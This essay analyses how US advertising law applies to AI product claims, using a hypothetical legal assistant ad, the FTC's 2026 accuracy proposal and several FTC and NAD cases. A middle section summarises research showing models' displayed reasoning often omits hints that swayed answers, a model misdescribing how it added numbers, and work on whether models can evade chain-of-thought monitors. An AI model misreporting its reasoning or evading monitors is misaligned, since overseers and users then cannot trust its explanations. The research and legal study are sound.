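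Courts have disagreed about whether safety claims for child car seats are puffery. According to Tushnet's blog, a federal court in New York held in March 2026 that such claims were not too vague. The maker, Nuna, had allegedly advertised its safety features and a testing regime that went beyond American requirements. Tushnet also reports that in another 2026 case, ElSayed v. Columbus Trading, the court called "higher standard of safety" puffery. The approach in the Nuna case seems better suited to AI, because a developer that calls its model safe and also describes its testing invites buyers to treat safety as something it measured.

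Sayyed objects that slogans the FTC relied on in its July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, such as "truth-seeking AI companion" and "Meet your thinking partner", are puffery under the agency's own 1983 statement because they are aspirational and nobody could prove them false. He is probably right about "truth-seeking" as a bare slogan. That would change if the company had trained the model to favour some other goal over accuracy, because a claim about what a company is trying to do can also be false.

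Vagueness can also count against an advertiser. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge in the Tesla case as saying that the name "Autopilot" follows "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

### When buyers cannot judge the product

The advertising scholar Ivan Preston traced the puffery defence to nineteenth-century sales between individuals. As Tushnet summarises his argument, courts then refused to help buyers who could easily have checked a statement, but helped those who could not. Later courts stopped making that distinction and began to assume that buyers find certain claims meaningless. Preston thought the newer rule particularly unsuitable for mass advertising, where people see far more claims than they could investigate.

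On Preston's and Hand's accounts, the puffery defence ought to be weak whenever the seller knows much more than the buyer, as is often the case with AI. Someone who asks an assistant a legal question usually does not know the answer, so they cannot tell a good reply from a fluent bad one. Protzmann's organisation, which runs NAD, likewise says that consumers may struggle to evaluate AI claims.

Sayyed thinks many AI services are easy to evaluate because users can compare them side by side and public benchmarking is almost instant, although he accepts that some outputs are harder to judge than others. Such comparisons weaken the puffery defence in another way, by making claims of superiority more plausible. People dismiss a claim to have compared every sunscreen on earth because no one would do it. But there are only a few leading AI assistants, and their makers do publish comparisons, as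 OpenAI did when it set its GPT-6 Astra against a Claude model. A buyer who reads "best AI model" might sensibly assume that somebody ran the tests.

If a court asks only what buyers understand, a seller can benefit from their ignorance. Tushnet describes two cases about televisions labelled "1080p", a standard of picture resolution. In 2008 a court treated the label as puffery because it meant nothing specific to an ordinary customer. The next year another court declined to follow that ruling, noting that Sony had printed the term on a specification sheet written for consumers. The second court was right. A false statement of what is in a medicine can harm people who don't know how the medicine works, just as a false claim of a "one-million-token context window" can harm a buyer who pays extra for it without knowing that it measures how much text a model can take in at once.

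### Testing the boast in Lumen's advertisement

A reviewer who meets a boast can ask:

1. What result would prove it false? If a tester could name one, treat the boast as a factual claim, however breezy it sounds.
2. Is the praise tied to an attribute such as speed, accuracy or safety? "Best smelling" is a closer call than "best".
3. Does a number, chart, rating, demonstration or named competitor appear near it?
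4. Would buyers expect the company to have made the comparison?
5. Could the intended buyer check the boast cheaply, before relying on the product for anything important?
6. If the company presents it as an opinion, does the speaker hold it, and would buyers assume that the speaker has expert grounds?

When the answers conflict, a survey can settle how buyers understand the line. A company that does not want to pay for one should either have evidence that the line is true when read as a factual claim or rewrite it.

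Sentence A, "The most helpful AI ever made", is probably puffery if it appears on a poster with only Lumen's name. "Helpful" specifies no task or unit, "ever made" is a flourish, and NAD accepted a sunscreen boast as puffery even though it named a particular quality. The company's position is still a little weaker than the sunscreen maker's, because AI developers do score models for helpfulness, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A determined opponent could therefore argue that the sentence has a testable meaning.

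Now suppose the company prints a bar chart beside the sentence, with Lumen at 91 on some benchmark and two competitors at 88 and 84. The chart adds the measure that the sentence lacked. Most readers would conclude that Lumen had beaten its competitors in a test of helpfulness, and the company would need evidence that it had. Accurate scores would not be enough. If the benchmark consisted of school mathematics problems, the company would be repeating Papa John's mistake of offering true facts that do not make the product better in the way the slogan suggests. It would also have to explain why the chart left out other leading assistants, since "ever made" covers them all.

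Sentence C may already make the boast read as a measurable claim, as a chart would, because "98% accurate on legal questions" comes only two sentences after it in the full advertisement. According to Loeb & Loeb, NAD thought in 2009 that "World's Best Kitchen Bag" was probably puffery on its own but a measurable claim beside statements about the bag's odour-blocking technology. Sentence C does not mention a competitor, so its link to "most helpful" is looser than a chart's would be, but a cautious company would still keep the two apart. On any page with figures, the company could replace the boast with a claim the figures support, such as "Lumen scored higher than these two assistants on this test in November 2026", with the assistants named.

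## Judging the words "understands", "reasons" and "thinks"

Sentence B of the Lumen advertisement, "Lumen understands what you mean and reasons through your problem", contains no figure or superlative. Its two verbs describe processes inside a machine, and a buyer can interpret them in three ways. On a functional reading, "reasons" means Lumen solves problems that take several steps. On a procedural reading, it means the steps Lumen displays are the ones that produce its answer. On a human-like reading, Lumen grasps what a problem means as a person would. A company can have excellent evidence for one reading and none for another.

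### Solving problems that need several steps

"Reasons" is true in the functional sense if the product usually gets the right answer to problems that nobody could answer in one step or from memory. "Understands what you mean" is true if the product usually does what the user wanted, even when the user worded the request badly. Neither test depends on how the product works internally.

The evidence that leading models can reason in this sense is now very strong. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and wrote the proofs in ordinary language. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is more impressive, because mathematicians wrote those problems for the test and no textbook contains the solutions. A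 court should now reject the argument that AI models cannot reason in this sense.

That helps OpenAI more than it helps Lumen's maker. A product may run on a much cheaper model than the one that set the record, and skill at mathematics doesn't prove skill at tenancy disputes. Lumen's maker needs results for its own product, on the kind of problem its advertisement brings to mind.

A dispute from 2025 shows how such tests can go wrong. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be gradually increased. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well at medium difficulty, but their accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles, even when the researchers supplied the solution method.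 Many commentators concluded that the models had only imitated reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which began as a joke and listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, and a model that must write out every move runs out of output space. When Lawsen asked for a short program to generate the moves instead, the models did well on the 15-disk puzzle. A more serious problem was that the Apple team had marked models down for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) then reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found some support for each side. Models still struggled at about eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, but they easily solved large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers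 left out the impossible ones.

Companies have since replaced all the models in that argument, so it is not evidence about today's products. But a trial over the functional reading would look roughly the same. Each side's experts would run the product on new problems and then argue about whether the problems were fair, which is a kind of dispute courts routinely handle.

### Whether the displayed steps produce the answer

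Many assistants show some working before they answer. A tenant who cannot judge a legal conclusion may still be able to follow the steps towards it, which gives them a reason to trust the answer. That reason is good only if the steps really led to the conclusion. The procedural reading is true if the steps include whatever decided the answer, and if changing an important step would change the answer.

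In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether the steps a model displays reveal what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. The displayed steps mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign of the hint.

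In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a different Anthropic team (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

The reasoning steps a model displays can be informative. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025, Google DeepMind) reports that a model can use an easy hint without writing anything down, but that when the task was hard enough for the model to need its written steps, those steps revealed what it was doing. Displayed reasoning is therefore most trustworthy on hard problems and least trustworthy when something simple sways the answer, such as a user making it obvious which answer they want, as people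 asking for legal help often do.

AI products often don't show users the model's full working. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the full working and showed users a summary that a model had written. A buyer who reads such a summary is relying on the working to reflect how the model reached its answer, and on the summary to be a fair account of the working.

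A court could test the procedural reading, though less easily than the functional one. Anyone can run the hint experiment on a product that displays its full working. If the product displays only a summary, the tester needs the company's records, which the FTC can demand and a rival can seek in a lawsuit. The 2025 percentages describe old models, and a newer one might do far better, so they would not prove anything about Lumen. But they do mean that Lumen's maker can't assume the steps are genuine. If it prints "see how Lumen reasons" beside a panel of steps it has never checked, it has made a factual claim without evidence, which is enough for the FTC to act.

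### Grasping meaning as a person does

No agreed test shows whether an AI product "understands", "reasons" or "thinks" in the human-like sense. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and matching Chinese symbols by following a rule book, so well that people outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though the person does not. Better test scores cannot settle this dispute, because both sides already accept that the answers are right.

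Researchers who build language software have been just as divided. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 51% of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Opinion has probably shifted since then as the models have improved, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding.

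Some of the sceptical arguments now come from people who oppose stricter rules for AI companies. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC in July 2026 that language models represent statistical patterns in language, and that text captures only part of how people use words in the world. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a note from the law firm ZwillGen, goes further and denies that models evaluate evidence. It cites research in which a model could name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed when asked who her son was. Those results came from models of about 2023, and the firm's conclusion that a model "cannot infer" such connections is hard to reconcile with systems that solve new research mathematics. An AI company that used this argument in its own defence would also have to explain why it advertises a product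 that "reasons".

The case may depend on whether buyers took the advertisement to mean that Lumen understands its users as a person does. A court could decide that, though it could not decide whether Lumen actually understands them that way. If the judge thinks people hear the verb as a figure of speech or an opinion, the company wins. If a survey shows that a significant minority heard a statement of fact, the company needs evidence for it and has none. The FTC treated unqualified "eco-friendly" claims similarly when it told companies not to make claims they could hardly support.

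### What buyers take the words to mean

Little research directly addresses how people respond to these words. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) came close in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written either in human terms, including words for thinking and understanding, or in plainer technical ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The kind of product affected trust more than the wording alone did.

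People might trust two products equally and still believe different things about them. In *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), 67% of the 300 Americans surveyed attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and people who used it more attributed more. Buyers who think a chatbot might be conscious may well take "understands" more literally than an engineer would. Participants saw no advertisements, so the study can't show how much of the belief comes from marketing.

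Lumen's maker could find out by running a copy test of sentence B in which the control group sees "Lumen answers questions about your problem".

### The FTC's accuracy proposal

In July 2026 the FTC put forward a fourth reading, which treats slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as promises about what an AI product is trying to do.

The proposal came from the White House. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models, and in particular to state laws that require companies to alter a model's truthful outputs. The FTC (2026) announced on 1 July that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft. The argument of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has four steps:

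1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that they design each system to give "the best output possible" within the limits of its technology and resources. The agency gets this from advertising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and from the general idea that people buy these products to solve problems.
2. Consumers believe it. They ask AI systems about medicine, money and relationships, and the agency cites a figure that over 90% of users do not check the answers.
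3. A company that designs its system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective", without telling users, has therefore misled them. The agency's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.
4. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was trying to comply with a state law. A state law that requires such deception gives way to Section 5.

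Errors that come from technical limits fall outside the theory. If Lumen invents a court case because language models sometimes invent things, its maker has not broken the supposed promise, which was only to aim for the best answer the technology allows. The maker would break it by training Lumen to leave out a line of cases the company disliked. ZwillGen thinks this boundary is unstable because developers choose how readily a model guesses or answers that it doesn't know, which partly determines how often it invents answers. But a company that sets this threshold to make answers more useful is still pursuing the user's goal, so it seems the exception ought to cover that choice. The agency also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech that the Constitution does not protect.

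A company can also avoid liability by disclosure. According to an extract from the draft in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), it would have to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". The usual rules on fine print apply. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that a notice that appeared only once would probably not be enough, and that the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further a product departs from what users expect. The agency does not specify any wording.

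The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the draft on 7 July as a proposed policy statement with no effective date, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Even a final version would not be binding. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), another law firm's note, ranks policy statements as the FTC's least binding tool and notes that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical. The exception is an ordinary case about a company that exaggerated how well its conversational AI could replace customer service staff.

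### Whether the slogans promise that much

Sayyed, the former FTC official, disputes the first step. He says that the slogans are puffery, that the agency lacks evidence of how consumers read them, and that the agency weakens its own case by conceding that AI companies "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy".

That concession hurts the agency less than he suggests, because the agency accuses companies of not striving. His point about evidence is much stronger, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make it too. They note that the FTC demands evidence from every advertiser but cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data itself. They also contrast xAI's slogan for its Grok chatbot, "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", with Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A buyer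 who compares the two would expect the products to behave differently, so it is difficult to find a single promise made by the whole industry.

The evidence for the second step is also thin. The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that represents low-income people, traced the figure on fact-checking to a study by Anthropic. NCLC (2026) notes that the study could track only 11 of the 24 behaviours that Anthropic associates with careful use of AI. It would have missed a user who ran the code, showed the draft to a colleague or threw the answer away. NCLC also cites a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time, and 21% said most or almost all of the time.

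The poll does not refute the FTC, however, because people can expect a weather forecaster to be wrong fairly often and still expect an honest attempt. Sayyed identifies the real gap in the FTC's argument. People's habit of not checking answers does not show what they think the developer trained the system to do, and they might assume that it balances accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several goals and that consumers often expect this, so it needs some way to tell which undisclosed goals would surprise them. It admits in a footnote that this line is difficult to draw.

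### Whether anyone could measure the steering

The third step requires a "worse output", and therefore a better one to compare it with. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein and the other two added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong. Sayyed would limit the theory to things an investigator can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources the company said it would, and would exclude marriage advice.

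NCLC objects to the FTC's use of bias removal as an example of a threat to accuracy. It argues that models learn discriminatory patterns from historical data and that correcting those patterns makes the results more accurate. ZwillGen cites early facial recognition systems, which worked well on white men and worse on other people until developers improved the training data. Both are right about cases like that one, where every face has a correct match. Their arguments are weaker against the FTC's hypothetical developer, who knows the correct answer and trains the model to give a different one.

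Sayyed also objects to the selection of examples. He says they run in one political direction, while the exemptions for safety and cybersecurity excuse other undisclosed departures from what the user asked for. Applied evenly, the theory would cover a chatbot whose maker had tuned it to flatter people so that they kept talking. He adds that the draft's only support for the idea that companies secretly distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

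Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF have a more basic complaint. Normally a company that makes a false claim can fix the problem by dropping it. Under the proposal, they say, a company that once described its product in a certain way must either build the product to match the FTC's interpretation of those words or publish a disclaimer that the FTC finds adequate. They consider this censorship and compare it to requiring newspapers to confess their bias. The free-speech objection is serious enough that a court might decide the case on that basis without ruling on the advertising questions.

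Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, written for a technology policy think tank, cite a precedent for caution. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a petition against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news. They contrast this with a 1967 case in which the FTC did act against the publisher Rodale Press for advertising that a health book would enable readers to prevent most diseases. The agency could check that promise without censoring the book.

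"Truth-seeking" looks more like "Fair and Balanced" than like the health book if the only way to check it is to read the answers and decide which are true. But an AI company also leaves written evidence of its aims, including its training guidelines and its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Suppose a company advertises "unfiltered answers" but its system prompt instructs the model to avoid criticising the company's owner. An investigator could establish the contradiction without judging anyone's opinions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to publish system prompts as an alternative to the FTC's plan. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness of this kind. They think such a rule might survive a constitutional challenge because the text already exists.

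### The case for the proposal

Supporters start with how much people now depend on these products. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies calls the draft an important step. It cites Pew Research Center figures showing that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and a 2023 study in which readers rated text from language models about as trustworthy as text written by people. It wants the FTC to go further and treat undisclosed reliance on state-controlled foreign media as a material omission.

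FDD's own research does not fit the FTC's theory well. FDD found that state-aligned outlets are overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts, which it attributes to the outlets publishing a great deal for free. No developer decided to favour them, so there is no steering in the FTC's sense. FDD's more practical suggestion is that companies that advertise accuracy keep records of their main data sources as part of their evidence for the claim.

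The best argument for the proposal is that buyers cannot see what a developer optimised for. They might catch a single bad answer by asking a second chatbot, but a slight, consistent bias is much harder to notice, especially on unfamiliar subjects, and competition will not discourage a bias that nobody notices. Even Sayyed thinks the draft addresses a real problem. He agrees with the FTC that AI has no exemption from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant and that errors from technical limits are different from deliberate design. TechFreedom accepts that an assistant that recommends products because of a hidden financial interest may be deceiving people, as a search engine would be if it disguised paid results.

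The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws raise free-speech problems but urges the FTC to be restrained about its own powers. Colorado's revised AI act, the FTC's main target, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exposes developers to liability for discriminatory results. Sayyed argues that if disclosure cures deception, as the FTC says, a company can adjust its model for Colorado, tell its users and comply with both state and federal law, which leaves no conflict to override the state law.

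The FTC would have a strong case against a single company over one specific statement about what its product aims for, if internal documents showed a different aim. It could bring that case without a new policy statement. A case based on the industry-wide promise would be much weaker, and a court would probably want the consumer evidence that is missing from the draft.

### Sentence B under each reading

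Most readers will take "Lumen understands what you mean and reasons through your problem" as a functional claim that Lumen copes with badly worded requests and solves problems that need several steps. The maker can defend that claim with tests of the current version on the muddled questions that real customers ask. Because sentence C mentions legal questions, some of the tests should involve legal problems in which one rule depends on another. If Lumen only looks up and rephrases stock answers, the sentence is false, even if leading models reason well.

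The procedural message of these words depends on their context. On a poster, "reasons" implies little about displayed steps, but beside a screenshot of Lumen working through an eviction notice line by line, it implies that those lines produced the answer. Unless the company has run something like the hint experiment on Lumen, it lacks evidence for that claim and should add a caption such as "a summary of Lumen's working, which may leave out things that affected the answer".

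Nobody can prove the human-like message true or false. If sentence B appeared alone, a judge would probably decide that few people take it literally and rule for the company. But sentence D says that Lumen cares how the user's day went. Reading that a product understands, reasons and cares gives people more reason to imagine that it has a mind, so a survey of the whole advertisement could produce quite different results from a survey of B alone.

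Under the FTC's proposal, "reasons through your problem" might also imply that Lumen is trying to find the best answer for the user. Sentence B is poor support for such a broad promise. Still, if a chain of law firms paid Lumen's maker to train it to steer tenants towards hiring a lawyer, the maker would face legal trouble under the existing law on omissions, whether or not the FTC adopts the draft.

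## Testing a performance claim before it is published

Tests can support the practical reading of sentence B, and only tests can support sentence C, because "98% accurate on legal questions" is a measurement. How much testing Lumen's maker needs depends on a rule the FTC set in a 1972 case about sunburn.

### What counts as a reasonable basis

Pfizer advertised that one of its products would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC dismissed its case against Pfizer but used it to announce the "reasonable basis" rule. The law firm Davis+Gilbert lists the six factors that determine how much support is reasonable, and they apply to sentence C as follows.

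| Pfizer factor | Sentence C |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | An exact figure for the product's main function |
| Type of product | Legal answers, which most customers cannot judge for themselves |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | People who cannot afford a lawyer learn where to get decent help |
| Ease of developing substantiation | A few lawyers could mark several hundred answers in a week or two |
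| Consequences of a false claim | A missed deadline, a lost case or an eviction |
| Support that experts would consider reasonable | Fresh questions, qualified markers and a pass mark chosen in advance |

An advertiser's best argument for a lighter standard is often that requiring years of research could stop a company from mentioning something useful and true. That argument does little for Lumen's maker because the test is so inexpensive.

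An advertisement can also raise the standard a company must meet by what it implies about the evidence. Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, a company that suggests it has a certain type of support must have it. A company that advertises a product as "tested by practising lawyers" must have had practising lawyers test it. Even the bare "98%" implies that somebody counted right and wrong answers.

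POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, spent more than $35 million on research and advertised that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It cited a reduction of about 30% in arterial plaque from a study in which only ten patients drank the juice, and kept citing it after two larger studies found no significant benefit. The FTC ruled in 2013 that because the company had claimed scientific proof, it needed the proof that scientists in the field would demand, which for these claims meant randomised trials. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the finding of deception but reduced the number of trials POM needed before any future disease claim from at least two to one, because it thought the FTC had not justified requiring two. The FTC can therefore require good evidence, but it has to justify requiring a particular number of studies.

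In its recent AI cases the FTC has required "competent and reliable evidence", which it defines as tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient when considered alongside all other relevant evidence, a condition that POM's plaque figure would fail.

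The definition works well for medicines, where researchers broadly agree on how to run a trial. It is harder to apply to AI because experts still argue about how to test these products, and many of the usual tests have known faults. But the four companies in the FTC's main cases on AI performance claims fell short in ways that no expert would defend. All four settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations, and each order binds only the company concerned.

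### Fixing the task

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It advertised "ironclad" demand letters and the power to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website also displayed a quotation, apparently from the *Los Angeles Times*, comparing the robot favourably with human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site for young people's contributions, according to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, issued in January 2025.

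The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer and hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe it in a "short phrase". The chatbot then asked for any further questions or concerns, answered them all with the same irrelevant message about account settings, and produced a half-page letter demanding money. A lawyer testing the product for one afternoon would have seen that it did not collect the facts a case depends on.

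"Like a lawyer" is too broad to test, so the first step is to break it into tasks. In its complaint against DoNotPay, the FTC read the slogan as a promise that the service would apply the relevant law to a subscriber's situation, avoid complications such as filing deadlines, and find legal violations on a small business's website. Each of these tasks has right and wrong answers. DoNotPay said it could find the violations using only the customer's email address, which the FTC alleged it could not do.

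The company should also decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a tenant asks Lumen whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and Lumen states the general rule correctly but omits a 30-day deadline for objecting. A marker who knows that the company hopes for 98% will be tempted to mark the answer correct. Two lawyers could mark each answer independently, without knowing which product wrote it, and a third could settle disagreements.

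Under the final FTC order, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not claim that a product performs a professional service as a professional would unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order's list of professional services includes law, accounting, translation, medicine and psychology. A service built on a 2026 model might do far better than the one the FTC investigated, but it would have to be tested before DoNotPay could call it a lawyer's equal.

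### Testing the use being sold

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or a program had written a piece of text. From late 2022 to mid-2024 it advertised the tool mostly to marketers, students and other writers, at times with the figure "98.3%". The figure came from a real test, but the test did not measure what the advertising claimed.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's AI-text detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and it did very well on academic text. Workado told customers that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays and could recognise text from several AI systems, including Claude and GPT-4. The students had also published the model's results on non-academic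 text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the machine-written passages.

The 53.2% figure is the share of machine-written passages the tool caught, but the FTC's press release described 53% as the accuracy rate. Accuracy is the share of all passages, human and machine-written, that the tool classifies correctly. If people wrote half of the test passages, a tool that caught 53.2% of the machine-written ones and correctly identified 95.8% of the human ones would be 74.5% accurate. A customer who wanted to know whether an AI-written advertisement would pass as human needed the 53.2% figure.

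Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools to independent testing. The FTC declined, reasoning that an order requiring sound evidence for every claim already covered the problem. That seems right here, because independent testers had already tested the tool on ordinary text and published the result, but Workado had quoted a different figure from the same testers.

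To test the use it is selling, Lumen would need questions like those its customers ask, in their own words. Multiple-choice questions from a law course leave out much of the difficulty. Real questions have missing facts and wrong assumptions, and often don't name the state the person lives in. A sound sample would come from past customers' questions, used with their consent and without their names, with each type of question appearing roughly as often as customers ask it. A company with no customers yet could pay people in the target market to describe their own legal problems.

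### Choosing the comparison

IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* compares that claim with public results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that tests such software. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms for testing, and in December 2023 none of them ranked in the top 100 on one central measure, how often the software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. Before a company claims to lead a market, it should check the claim against public test results, particularly if it submitted its product for those tests.

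The company also advertised "zero gender or racial bias", although its error rates in the same tests differed by sex and region of birth. It said it had trained the software on "millions of faces", but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. And it said a photo or video could not fool its system.

Claims that use words such as "zero" or "cannot" are unusually hard to support with a test. If a system resists 300 attempts to fool it with photographs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a system that fails that often has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 300. Passing 3,000 attempts without a failure would lower that limit to about 0.1%. No amount of testing lowers it to zero, so an honest advertiser gives the number of attempts.

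Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to more than 800 schools as a better alternative to metal detectors. The FTC alleged that it had promised the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The scanner may have caught most knives at one setting and seldom flagged a laptop at another, but a school can use only one setting at a time. Anyone testing such a product should therefore measure the detection rate, false alarm rate and staffing cost at the same setting, and test a metal detector in the same doorway for comparison.

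Evolv also had an outside report, which it promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's charge that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at their conferences. An outside report adds little if the company can edit the results. A better protection is a written agreement, made before testing starts, that the testers will publish whatever they find.

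The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about detection, false alarms or test results. It also required the company to let certain schools cancel their contracts, excluding those that had tried the scanners in a pilot of at least 30 days before buying.

A test can also go wrong by measuring people's opinions of a product when the claim is about its performance. Microsoft advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive after six, ten and more than ten weeks. In *Microsoft Corporation (Microsoft 365 Copilot)* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) stated the general rule that a claim conveying both subjective and objective results requires objective testing. It found that the surveys measured how productive people felt, which was a poor fit for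 a message about how much work they did. According to BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, NAD recommended that Microsoft change or drop certain productivity claims. During the review, Microsoft discontinued several others, including "Writing a first draft 43% faster" and a projected return on investment of 112% to 457%.

People can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Programming tools have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is not evidence of how much today's tools speed up or slow down work. But because users can misjudge their speed, a company should time the work, choosing at random which tasks are done with the tool and which without it.

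Microsoft's evidence was more successful on file size. NAD thought the advertising implied that Copilot could handle files of any size, while support pages gave limits of about 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting. Microsoft's records of a typical working week showed that very few requests failed or were cut short because a file was too large, and other records showed that few customers had complained. NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used the product. A company with good data about ordinary use can sometimes show that a limitation doesn't matter.

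### Testing the version on sale

A test must use the product that customers will get, so that product must exist when the test is run. Apple announced its Apple Intelligence features in June 2024 and promoted them for the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September without any of them. Apple released them in stages from 28 October, adding image tools and a connection to ChatGPT in December and priority notifications at the end of March 2025. It had not released a more capable version of its Siri assistant when the National Advertising Division (NAD) finished its review in April 2025.

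The National Advertising Division (NAD) decision *Apple Inc. (Apple Intelligence)* (2025) found that Apple's heading "Available Now" conveyed that all the features listed under it were part of the launch. Apple pointed to a footnote saying that some features would arrive "in the coming months", and to its press releases and support pages. NAD thought these hard to notice and inconsistent with the heading. It accepted a bold line that Apple later placed directly under each Siri claim, saying that the feature was still in development. Apple said it disagreed with NAD about the features it had since released but would follow the recommendations.

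A class action over the same Apple advertising, *Landsheft*, led to a $250 million settlement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). A company can announce a future feature if it says clearly that the feature is not ready. Apple could have avoided most of the trouble by moving a few words from the footnote to the heading.

Lumen's maker could make the same mistake in a less obvious way. Developers often test a model at its most expensive setting, which gives it plenty of time to answer each question, and then sell a faster, cheaper setting to customers on the basic plan. If the company measured 98% at the expensive setting but sells the cheaper one, it has no evidence that the product on sale reaches 98%.

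### How benchmark scores mislead

Many AI companies skip this work and quote a score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run and let buyers compare products, but an accurate score can still mislead customers about what they will get.

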